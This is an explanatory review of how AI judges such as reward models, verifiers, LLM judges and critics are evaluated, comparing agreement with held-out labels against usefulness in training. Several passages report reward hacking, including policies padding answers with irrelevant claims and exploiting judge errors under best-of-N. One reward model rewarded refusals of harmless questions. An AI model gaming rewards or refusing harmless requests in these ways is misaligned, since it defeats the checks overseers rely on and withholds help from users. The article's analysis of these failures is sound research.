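# When an AI judge's agreement with held-out labels falls while its usefulness rises

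## What does it mean for a judge to agree with labels, and what is the judge for?

An AI judge is a model or rule that scores or labels the outputs of an AI system. Developers rely on judges because language models write far more than people can read. Training one model may take thousands or millions of batches of answers, and every answer needs a score. To choose between two judges, a developer usually compares both with a fixed set of labelled examples and keeps the one that matches more labels. This check is quick and inexpensive, but it is indirect, because developers build judges for purposes other than reproducing existing labels, such as scoring answers during training. A judge that matches fewer labels may serve its purpose better.

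### Kinds of judge

A reward model learns from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt, and it learns to give the chosen answer the higher score. The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) sets out in full. It converts the gap between two scores into a probability. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the chance that people prefer the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of two means about 88%. Adding ten points to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, because the gaps stay the same.

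A verifier decides whether an answer is correct. In mathematics a short program can compare the final answer with the known one, and in coding it can run unit tests. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) points out that no exact checker exists for proofs, partial credit or open-ended answers, so developers use learned judges instead. Rule-based verifiers also make mistakes. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) notes that they can misread the format of an answer and usually ignore the intermediate steps, and that unit tests are always incomplete.

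Developers can also give the grading to a language model with written instructions, called an LLM judge. The instructions often include a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. In the set-up that *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies, the judge answers true or false on each criterion, and the score is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total positive weight. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes that rubrics extend training beyond mathematics and code but make it depend heavily on the quality of the judge.

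A monitor watches a running system or population and flags cases for action. For example, safety filters such as Llama Guard intercept prompts and responses in chat products.

### Counting matches

Developers usually test a judge on items labelled by people or a trusted procedure. They keep some of these items out of the judge's training, then count how often the judge matches these held-out labels. For a reward model, each item is a prompt with a better and a worse answer. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts. Most have one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% on those.

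Accuracy is the share of the judge's verdicts that match the labels. On preference pairs, it is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie as half a match.

Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for chance agreement. The formula is κ = (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the observed share of matches and e is the share expected by chance. If people marked 10 of 100 answers as harmful, a judge that calls everything harmless matches 90 labels, but chance would also give 90%, so its kappa is 0. A second judge that flags ten answers, five of them correctly, also matches 90 labels (85 harmless, 5 harmful). Chance would now give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so its kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

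Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) explains that it handles several raters and missing ratings, and that on an ordered scale it can count small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits judges that give a score instead of a verdict. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. It does not depend on where the developer sets the cut-off.

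When one label dominates, e comes close to 1 and a few misses can sharply lower kappa. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of boundary violations by coding agents, found that several LLM judges had kappa near or below zero on rare violations despite high raw agreement. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports the raw percentage beside kappa and alpha. There is also no fixed pass mark. It is common to compare the judge's kappa with the kappa that human experts reach among themselves, as *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) does. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median kappa of 0.78 between LLM judges and human experts across ten studies.

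Which of two judges agrees more with the labels can depend on the metric. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) scored judges that could answer 0, 0.5 or 1. On that scale, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the labels 87.5% of the time and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B 84.0%. When *AgentJudgeBench* collapsed the scale to pass or fail, the smaller model led by 97.0% to 95.4%, because it had answered 0.5 more often. So a claim that one judge agrees less than another should name the metric.

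### Four jobs

Developers use judges in four main ways, and usefulness means something different in each.

- **Training a policy.** The policy is the model under training, and the judge's scores steer it. The judge is useful if the trained policy is good. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call this the "ultimate test" of a reward model and add that running it is prohibitively expensive, which is why cheaper tests exist at all.
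- **Best-of-N.** The policy writes N answers to one prompt and the judge picks the highest-scoring one. No training takes place. The judge is useful if the picked answer is really good, and a larger N offers both more good answers and more chances to pick one that merely fools the judge. On one coding benchmark, Frick and colleagues saw exactly this happen to many reward models as N rose towards 32.
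- **Ranking systems.** The judge scores the answers of several systems, and its totals put the systems in order. The judge is useful if that order is right. Its errors on single answers matter only as far as they change the order.
- **Triggering action.** A monitor's flag may block a reply, stop an agent or send a case to a person. The monitor is useful if the action prevents harm and the false alarms do not cost more than they save.

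### How a reward model trains a policy

The first job needs the most explanation, because the judge's own scores change what it will later have to judge. The procedure bears the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and in outline it runs like this:

1. Developers take a language model that already follows instructions, sample pairs of its answers, and ask people which answer in each pair is better.
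2. They train a reward model on these choices.
3. The policy, which starts as a copy of the same language model, writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each answer.
4. The training algorithm compares each score with a baseline, such as the average score for that prompt. It then adjusts the policy so that answers above the baseline become more likely and answers below it less likely.
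5. A penalty on drift from the starting model keeps the policy from changing too fast or too far. Steps 3 and 4 repeat many times.

People's labels enter only in step 1. From step 3 onwards the policy learns from scores on new answers that nobody has labelled.

Answers that come from the policy under training are on-policy, and answers from other models are off-policy. Lambert notes that in preference tuning, people often count answers from the policy's starting version as on-policy too. The answers in RewardBench 2 are largely off-policy for any one developer, since they come from 20 different models and some human writers. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model trained on the starting model's answers becomes inaccurate as training makes the policy's answers less like them. If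 the reward model cannot represent human preferences perfectly, more labels of the same kind do not fix this.

To find out whether the policy improves, someone has to score it independently of the reward model. Human scores are expensive, so researchers often use a gold judge, a stronger judge whose scores they treat as the truth. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the best-known version in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, in place of people, to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. When they optimised against the smaller models, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. The method is cheap and repeatable, but its results strictly concern agreement with another model, which has its own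 faults.

A score that rises while quality drops is a sign of reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score by exploiting the judge's errors instead of improving. This requires no intention to cheat, since step 4 reinforces whatever scores well. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes a reward that counts every supported claim in an answer and gives relevance little weight. The policy learned to pad its answers with true but irrelevant claims. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), a reward model for harmlessness rewarded policies for refusing harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A second reward model, which was not used in the training, penalised the same refusals.

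### An example with easy and hard pairs

A judge with lower agreement could be the better one to train against. Suppose 80% of the pairs in a test set are easy, with one answer plainly worse, and 20% are hard, with answers that are close in quality.

| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Whole test set | Policy that produces only hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 95% | 50% | 86% | 50% |
| Judge B | 80% | 75% | 79% | 75% |

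Judge A scores 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = 86% on the test set, and judge B scores 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 75 = 79%, so a developer who relies on the test set keeps A. But if the policy produces only hard pairs, A does no better than chance, while B is right 75% of the time. If h is the share of hard pairs, A's accuracy is 95 − 45h and B's is 80 − 5h, so B is more accurate whenever h exceeds 37.5%.

The numbers are invented, but uneven profiles are common. On RewardBench 2, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B averaged 84.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro, working as an LLM judge, averaged 79.5%. On the mathematics questions, however, Gemini scored 89.8% and Skywork 77.6%. There is also reason to expect policies to produce many hard pairs, because one model's answers to a prompt tend to resemble each other more than answers from different models do. When Frick and colleagues tested judges on pairs of one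 correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, the best judge averaged only 69%.

A's strength on easy pairs does not make up for this if those pairs hardly ever arise. Shang and colleagues proved, for a simplified kind of policy, that wrong scores on answers the policy is very unlikely to give have almost no effect on training. Still, the example shows only that the order of two judges can flip. It assumes that accuracy on the policy's own pairs determines how well training goes, and it does not show how often real test sets differ this much from those pairs.

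### Three patterns that look alike

Several findings circulate as proof that agreement misleads, and they support quite different conclusions.

In a true reversal, one judge matches more labels than another but gives worse results in use, so a developer who chooses by agreement picks the worse judge.

It is a milder problem when two judges agree equally well with the labels but one is more useful, because the test misses a difference between them rather than ranking them in the wrong order. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) compared versions of its reward model POLAR with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. They did about equally well on preference tests, but the larger one was notably better for training policies.

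Even when a reward model agrees closely with held-out labels, the quality of a policy trained against it can eventually fall. This is a good reason to stop training early, but it concerns a single judge over time and does not show that a judge with lower agreement would have held up better. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score eventually fell under reward models of various sizes, but that larger reward models and those trained on more data generally reached higher gold scores.

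Lower agreement is usually a sign of a worse judge. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models for best-of-N selection and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and the quality of the selected answers. Frick and colleagues trained nine policies with nine reward models and collected 12,190 blind human votes comparing the results. Of the measures they tried, accuracy on human preference pairs best predicted how people rated the policies. *ResponseRank* (2025) likewise found that more accurate reward models generally led to better policies in simulated control tasks.

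Reversals do occur, as Zhang and colleagues report for LLM judges, but anyone who claims one has to show it with a fair comparison. Both judges must be tested on the same labels with the same metric, then used for the same job with the same policy and settings, and a separate grader must score the outcome. The difference in outcomes must also exceed the noise between runs. In one of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, two answer formats for the same judge led to policies that scored 0.140 and 0.139 on a medical benchmark, with a standard deviation of 0.006 to 0.007 between runs. That difference is too small to show which format is more useful.

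## Has a less accurate judge been seen to produce better results?

A less accurate judge has produced better results in a handful of experiments, but most of the differences are small and no experiment meets every condition for a fair comparison. The most direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who compared several ways for an LLM judge to give its verdict. Other possible examples involve reward models made harder to manipulate, small reward models taken from different points in their training, and critics, which are judges that also advise a policy on how to revise its answer.

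### Ratings against true/false verdicts

An LLM judge can mark each criterion of a rubric true or false, or rate from 0 to 10 how well the answer meets it. Zhang and colleagues compared the two formats by training two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, separately on medical and science questions. The judge was either the small Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the more capable GPT-OSS-20B. Each pair of runs differed only in the format. GPT-OSS-120B then graded the trained policies on two test sets per subject, giving 16 comparisons, eight for each judge.

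Three stronger models (GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2) labeled answers that the policies wrote during training, and accuracy was measured against those labels. An outdated test set therefore cannot explain a mismatch between accuracy and results here.

With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true/false verdicts in all four settings (two policies in two subjects). Yet they produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons:

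| Policy | Test set | True/false | Ratings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | HealthBench (medicine) | 0.158 ± 0.014 | 0.164 ± 0.003 | +0.006 |
| | RaR-Medicine | 0.280 ± 0.005 | 0.285 ± 0.006 | +0.005 |
| | ResearchQA (science) | 0.383 ± 0.005 | 0.402 ± 0.028 | +0.019 |
| | RaR-Science | 0.334 ± 0.006 | 0.349 ± 0.005 | +0.015 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HealthBench (medicine) | 0.261 ± 0.004 | 0.269 ± 0.003 | +0.008 |
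| | RaR-Medicine | 0.321 ± 0.004 | 0.326 ± 0.005 | +0.005 |
| | ResearchQA (science) | 0.557 ± 0.007 | 0.589 ± 0.014 | +0.032 |
| | RaR-Science | 0.522 ± 0.007 | 0.520 ± 0.011 | −0.002 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations over repeated runs. As a rough test, a gain should exceed the sum of the two standard deviations. Three of the seven gains do: RaR-Science for the first policy, and HealthBench and ResearchQA for the second. Seven gains out of eight is also weaker evidence than it looks. Eight coin tosses give seven or more heads only about 3.5% of the time, but these eight results are not independent, because each trained policy appears on two test sets. They amount to four comparisons between formats. Ratings did better on both test sets in three of them and on one test set in the fourth.

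With the smaller judge, the pattern reversed. Ratings raised accuracy in three of four settings but won only three of eight comparisons. This is also a mismatch, because the more accurate format was usually less useful. However, only one of the five losses passes the same rough test (0.505 ± 0.002 against 0.516 ± 0.005, for Qwen3-1.7B on RaR-Science). When Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both policy and judge, ratings won three of four comparisons, by 0.004 to 0.024. Those scores come from the best checkpoint of each run and lack standard deviations.

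The main weakness is how the experiment measures accuracy. A true/false verdict scores 1 if it matches the majority of the three labelling models and 0 if it doesn't. A rating loses 0.1 for each point of distance from the mean of their ratings. Suppose the three models rate an answer 8, 9 and 10, and the judge rates it 7. The judge scores 0.8. In the true/false format, all four would probably answer "true", and the judge would score 1. The bias can also favour ratings. If the judge answers "true" and the labelling models answer "false", the judge scores 0, whereas a rating of 6 against a mean of 4 still scores 0.8.

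The two accuracy figures are on different scales, which could account for part or all of the fall. A cleaner test would convert the ratings to pass or fail and compare both formats against the same majority vote.

A second concern is that GPT-OSS-120B both supplies one of the three votes behind the labels and grades the policies. This overlap is a poor explanation for the mismatch between accuracy and usefulness, because a judge whose verdicts resemble those of GPT-OSS-120B should score higher on both. But "better policy" here means one graded higher by a single language model, which belongs to the same family as the judge in the table.

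Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage of ratings mainly to finer scores, which leave fewer answers tied and so give the policy more to learn from. In seven of eight settings, ratings also changed less when the judge scored the same answer again.

### Changes that moved both measures the same way

Two other comparisons in the same study avoid the problem of scale because every judge in them gives true/false verdicts. In both, accuracy and usefulness mostly rose and fell together.

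One comparison varied whether the judge wrote its critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. Putting the verdict first gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings and the best policy, counting ties, in 12 of 16 comparisons, including all eight with the small judge. Some of these gains are larger than any in the table above. On RaR-Science, for instance, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose from 0.302 ± 0.003 with the critique first to 0.346 ± 0.002 with the verdict first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then stick to it in the verdict.

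Finer scores do not explain this gain. In medicine, putting the verdict first made the small judge's scores tie more often (from 36.3% to 43.7% of answer pairs for one policy and from 38.0% to 45.5% for the other), yet the policies still improved slightly.

The other comparison concerns batching, or asking the judge about all criteria in one call to save money. Batching lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and gave the worse policy in 10 of 16 comparisons. It also made the small judge more lenient, especially towards criteria early in the list. Batching won the other six comparisons by at most 0.006, always within the noise, but lost by up to 0.039, so a developer who chose by accuracy would have chosen well here.

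A judge's usefulness also depends on how it is used, even with the same policy. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B to pick the best of several finished answers, and its picks beat a single unselected answer in every setting. They then used it for beam search, in which the judge scores unfinished answers after each line and the policy continues only the most promising ones. On science questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 55.1 without guidance and 40.5 with the judge's guidance at the smallest search budget. A judge's accuracy on complete answers may therefore be a poor guide to how well it scores unfinished ones.

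### Reward models hardened against manipulation

A developer may accept a slightly less accurate reward model if it is harder to fool. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested this trade-off in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* by adding tampered answers to reward model training. They scrambled characters and words, swapped in words chosen to raise the score, and inserted unrelated sentences. The training penalized the reward model whenever a tampered answer outscored its original. It also required the model to rank pairs correctly after small shifts in the numbers that represent each word. They compared models given medium and high strengths of this training with an ordinary reward model. All three started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and were trained on the same preference data.

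| Reward model | Held-out loss (lower is better) | RewardBench 2 | Human preference pairs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.157 | 70.3% | 63.4% | 66.9% |
| Medium strength | 0.154 | 71.4% | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| High strength | 0.158 | 70.3% | 63.9% | 67.1% |

Tamber and colleagues then trained policies against each reward model, and Gemini 3 Flash compared the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. Policies trained with the high-strength reward model won 46.5% of comparisons with the ordinary model's policies and lost 42.5%. With a stronger penalty on drift from the starting model, they won 45.8% and lost 38.9%. The rest were ties. Both differences are statistically significant. The policies trained with the high-strength reward model also drifted less from the starting model.

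This looks like a reversal only because the high-strength reward model has the worse loss, which is a different measure from accuracy. On a preference pair, the standard loss is ln(1 + e^−d), where d is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. A gap of 2 gives a loss of 0.13 and a gap of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.47, yet accuracy counts both as correct. A reward model can therefore have a worse loss just because it separates the answers by smaller margins. The high-strength model was as accurate as the ordinary one on RewardBench 2 and slightly more accurate on human preference pairs, so a developer choosing by average accuracy would have preferred it. A developer choosing by loss would have made the wrong choice, but the two losses differed by only 0.001.

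The comparison between the two hardened models is more informative. The medium-strength model had the better loss and was 0.7 points more accurate on average, but its policies were not significantly better than the high-strength model's. The significance tests account for variation between prompts but not between training runs.

Among the smaller reward models, with 3 billion parameters, the two hardened versions may have been less accurate than the ordinary one, each averaging 62.9% against its 63.3%. They were clearly harder to fool. Character and word scrambling eventually made a rejected answer outscore the chosen one in 93.3% of cases for the ordinary model and 62.7% for the medium-strength hardened one. But the win rates that Tamber and colleagues report come from the larger models, so they do not show whether the less accurate 3-billion-parameter models trained better policies.

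*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar benefit from a different method. The team trained a separate policy to write answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores poorly, then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as rejected examples. The resulting reward model scored 83.99% on the original RewardBench, against 83.29% for an ordinary one, but policies trained with it kept improving for two to three times as many steps. The two models therefore differed greatly in usefulness at nearly equal accuracy, but this is not a case of the less accurate judge producing better results. In simpler experiments with a gold judge, the best score the policy reached rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that the score did not collapse afterwards. A developer who stops training early would see less of this benefit.

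### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made the idea that a reward model can be too accurate well known in an earlier paper, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*. They used QA-FEEDBACK, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions that need long answers, and trained reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. To get a range of accuracies, they took reward models after anywhere from a few to several thousand training steps. Accuracy ran from 49% to 69% for relevance, from 64% to 77% for factuality and from 44% to 70% for completeness.

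The policies were T5-small, T5-base and T5-large, older language models with roughly 60, 220 and 770 million parameters. Chen and colleagues report that the best policy for every quality and model size came from a moderately accurate reward model rather than the most accurate one.

There are two proposed explanations for why a moderately accurate reward model can produce a better policy than a highly accurate one. The first is that a highly accurate reward model leads the policy to overfit and so generalise poorly. The second is that a moderately accurate reward model gives more varied rewards, which encourage the policy to try a wider range of answers.

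The paper's measurements only partly support the second explanation. The reward model that produced the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards for factuality. The policies' drift from their starting point shows no consistent pattern either. Compared with training under the most accurate reward model, training under the one that produced the best policy led to less drift for relevance and more for factuality and completeness. The overfitting explanation is hard to reconcile with the accuracy measurements, which used separate test data, where an overfitted reward model would normally do worse.

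Chance is another, simpler possible explanation for the finding. If ten reward models are all good enough that only chance separates their policies, the most accurate one will produce the best policy only one time in ten, and a less accurate one will do so the other nine times. Chen and colleagues would need repeated runs for each reward model to rule this out, but their training settings list a single random seed. They plot the results as surfaces over accuracy and training steps, which makes it hard to judge how much better the best policy was than its neighbours.

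The grading is weak as well. Three other reward models, with accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, scored the policies. These graders were only about as accurate as the most accurate reward models under test. Random errors would largely average out over many questions, but a consistent bias, for example towards longer answers, would not.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they used one dataset, one family of policies and one type of reward model, and they call for tests on newer models. But in broader comparisons by Frick and colleagues and by Malik and colleagues, more accurate judges generally gave better results. Neither group repeated the QA-FEEDBACK experiment, so their results do not directly refute it, but they make it unlikely that moderate accuracy is generally best.

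### Critics that judge well and advise badly

Critics offer a cleaner test, because the outcome does not depend on another model's opinion. A critic reads an answer, decides whether it is correct and explains how to improve it. The policy then writes a revised answer, and an answer key or a set of unit tests shows whether the revision is correct. Agreement is the accuracy of the critic's verdicts. Usefulness is the accuracy of the revised answers, which follows from a simple sum:

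revised accuracy = original accuracy + share of answers repaired − share of answers spoiled

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, report every term in this sum for competitive programming problems. The policy, Qwen2.5-Coder, solved 7.88% of the problems at the first attempt. When the same model also served as the critic, revision changed 2.30% of all solutions from wrong to right and 1.82% from right to wrong, which brought the final score to 8.36%.

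Xie and colleagues then fine-tuned the critic on critiques written with access to test results. The F1 score of its verdicts rose from 61.19 to 68.55. F1 combines how many errors a judge catches with how many of the errors it flags are real. But the final score stayed at 8.36%. The fine-tuned critic prompted more repairs (3.52%) but also more damage (3.03%), and the damage affected more than a third of the solutions that had been correct.

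The last step used reinforcement learning to reward critiques that led to correct revisions. F1 barely rose, to 69.10, but the final score rose to 11.76% because repairs increased to 4.73% and damage fell to 0.85%. An earlier, much larger gain in F1 had brought no benefit.

These results separate the two measures without reversing them. Reversals do appear in the experiments of Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, who compared five ways of training critics on mathematics problems. Two of them fine-tune the critic: SFT uses example critiques, and STaR uses the critic's own critiques that led to correct revisions. Retroformer and CTRL, which is the method of Xie and colleagues, apply reinforcement learning and reward successful revisions. Critique-RL first rewards correct verdicts and then rewards successful revisions while keeping the verdicts accurate. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice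 algebra problems, the results were as follows, with the policy and critic built from Qwen2.5 models of two sizes:

| Critic | Verdict accuracy, 3B | Revised answers, 3B | Verdict accuracy, 7B | Revised answers, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | – | 50.00% | – | 63.39% |
| SFT | 61.97% | 46.46% | 68.67% | 59.45% |
| STaR | 66.13% | 50.39% | 72.18% | 57.87% |
| Retroformer | 58.44% | 51.18% | 70.56% | 63.39% |
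| CTRL | 62.20% | 53.54% | 71.66% | 64.96% |
| Critique-RL | 69.92% | 56.69% | 78.09% | 65.75% |

At both sizes, STaR gave more accurate verdicts than CTRL but led to worse revisions. At the larger size, its verdicts were the second most accurate of all, yet its revisions were the worst, 5.5 points below the score with no critic. This happens because revision depends on the critic's advice as well as its verdict, and a critic can correctly call an answer wrong but still give advice that misleads the policy.

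On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 3B version of STaR had the least accurate verdicts of the five (74.79%) but the second-best revisions (71.95%).

Xi and colleagues tested the critics on three datasets at two sizes. Without Critique-RL, that gives 36 pairs of critics to compare, and in 15 of them the critic with the less accurate verdicts led to the more accurate revisions. In eight of the 15, the critics differ by more than a point on both measures. But the test sets are small. AQuA has 254 problems, so the 7.1-point gap between CTRL and STaR at the larger size is a difference of 18 answers. If we treat the two scores as independent, that gap is about 1.6 standard errors, and none of the 15 gaps in revised accuracy reaches two standard errors.

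Accurate verdicts still help. Critique-RL had the best verdicts and the best revisions in all six settings. When Xi and colleagues stopped protecting verdict accuracy in its second stage, that accuracy fell from 82.8% to 77.7% on the MATH dataset, and the accuracy of revised answers fell from 48.6% to 47.3%. They also found that critics rewarded only for successful revisions tended to become either too cautious, leaving wrong answers alone, or too eager, spoiling right ones.

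### How firm the evidence is

The grades below are based on the conditions for a fair comparison. "Moderate" means that the reversal appears in several comparisons, but it is unclear whether one condition was met.

| Case | Less accurate judge more useful? | Grade | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics on mathematics (Xi and colleagues) | In 15 of 36 pairs | Moderate | Each gap could be noise |
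| Ratings with GPT-OSS-20B (Zhang and colleagues) | In 7 of 8 comparisons | Moderate | Accuracy uses two different scales |
| True/false verdicts with the small judge (Zhang and colleagues) | In most comparisons | Weak | Two scales, and mostly within the noise |
| Moderately accurate reward models (Chen and colleagues) | Reported for all three qualities | Weak | One seed and weak graders |
| High-strength reward model (Tamber and colleagues) | No, only its loss was worse | None for accuracy | Loss differs by 0.001 |

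The critics are the strongest case because their verdicts share one scale and the outcome is checked against an answer key. But critics are a special kind of judge, whose advice matters as much as their verdicts. For judges that only give scores, the best case is the comparison of ratings with true/false verdicts. Scoring both formats against the same labels would either make that case much stronger or eliminate it.

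## Why can a more accurate reward model teach more slowly?

Accuracy depends only on the order of a reward model's scores, but the size of a training update depends on how far apart the scores are. A reward model can therefore rank every answer correctly and still produce very small updates. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) formalized this idea in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* and tested it on small language models. Their argument is about how fast the policy learns, so it matters most when training stops early, as it usually does in RLHF.

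### Order and distance

For a given prompt, let r be the reward model's score and g the true reward. Accuracy is the share of answer pairs that both put in the same order:

accuracy = P[ sign(r(y) − r(y′)) = sign(g(y) − g(y′)) ]

The pairs y and y′ can come from any source, including a fixed test set. Reward variance, by contrast, always uses answers that the policy itself is likely to write:

variance = E[ (r(y) − average score)² ] = ½ E[ (r(y) − r(y′))² ]

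Suppose a policy gives answer A or answer B with equal probability, and A is better. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both models are 100% accurate, but the variance of their scores is 0.16 for the first and 0.0001 for the second. If p is the probability of A, the gradient (the rate at which the average score rises as training favours A) is p(1 − p) times the gap between the scores. This is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for the first model and 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005 for the second, so the gradient is 40 times smaller with the second model.

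Multiplying the second model's scores by 40 would fix this example, and Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. But a common scale doesn't guarantee enough variance within each prompt. A reward model may give high scores on easy prompts and low scores on hard ones while barely separating the answers to any single prompt. Training algorithms that compare answers to the same prompt don't use the differences between prompts. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), the policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and differences between answers to the same prompt accounted for only 15.7% of the variance in ordinary rubric scores on medical questions and 17.6% on science questions.

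Developers have to estimate the gradient from a few sampled answers, and larger scores also magnify the errors in that estimate. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling the scores did not change their results.

### A minimum training time

Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on the time training needs to raise the average true reward by a chosen amount:

time ≥ C × V^(−1/3)

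V is the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. C depends on the size of the gain, the penalty on drift, the maximum length of an answer and how strongly the policy's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. Because the minimum time scales with V^(−1/3), an eightfold drop in V doubles it, and a thousandfold drop, such as from 0.1 to 0.0001, makes it ten times longer.

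The proof has four steps:

1. Choose a distance c and divide the possible answers into those that score within c of the average and those that score further away.
2. The near answers contribute to the gradient at most an amount proportional to c, because their scores hardly differ.
3. By Chebyshev's inequality, the far answers have a total probability of at most V/c², which limits their contribution too. Setting c to about V^(1/3) makes both limits proportional to V^(1/3).
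4. A small gradient could still grow quickly once training starts. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the variance itself grows slowly when it is low, so the policy stays close to its starting point for a time proportional to V^(−1/3).

The theorem guarantees slow training when variance is low, but it does not guarantee fast training, or training towards better answers, when variance is high.

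### Perfect accuracy with slow training

Theorem 2 compares two extreme reward models. One ranks all answers correctly but scores them all between 0 and 1/T, where T can be any large number. The variance of its scores is therefore at most 1/T², and the time to reach the chosen gain grows at least in proportion to T.

The other reward model gives the top score to one good answer and ranks all the others in the wrong order, with scores close to zero. With 1,000 possible answers, its accuracy is at most 0.2%. Yet the policy moves quickly towards the good answer, in a time at most proportional to 1 divided by that answer's initial probability. This can still be a long time if the policy almost never writes the good answer at the start.

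Rescaling the accurate model's scores would fix the problem in this simple version, but Razin and colleagues point out a variant that rescaling cannot fix. In that variant, the reward model gives a high score to an excellent answer that the policy almost never writes, and nearly equal scores to all the others. Its scores already span a wide range, but they barely differ among the answers the policy usually writes, which are the ones that matter for training.

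The full theorem covers almost any pair of accuracies, including pairs in which the more accurate reward model trains faster. It therefore shows that accuracy alone cannot determine which reward model trains faster, not that inaccuracy helps.

The better reward model also depends on the policy (Theorem 3). Suppose two answers are both good, and each of two reward models rewards only one of them. A policy that often writes the first answer learns quickly from the model that rewards it and very slowly from the other. The order flips for a policy that often writes the second answer. This holds even if both policies start with the same average quality, so a single leaderboard of reward models cannot be right for every policy.

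All three theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small training steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples. Theorem 1 covers language models in general, but Theorems 2 and 3 assume a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, so learning about one answer has no direct effect on similar ones. Real language models generalise between similar answers.

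The argument also does not apply to best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring answer and so uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N.

### Tests with trained reward models

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold judge and treated its scores as the "true" reward. They also trained five reward models, varying the share of prompts paired with on-policy answers from 0% to 100% and pairing the rest with UltraFeedback's own answers.

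They also built a sixth reward model that was perfectly accurate but had low variance, by dividing the true reward's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
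| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect accuracy, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with low variance raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. Training on one of the imperfect models even improved the policy faster at first than training on the true reward. The true reward's variance may explain this, because the table shows it is lower than that of any of the five trained models.

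The imperfect models' advantage lasted only for the first couple of epochs out of six. In the software that Razin and colleagues used, two epochs make one full pass over the prompts. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could fall because of reward hacking. Policies trained with accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward with less drift from the starting policy.

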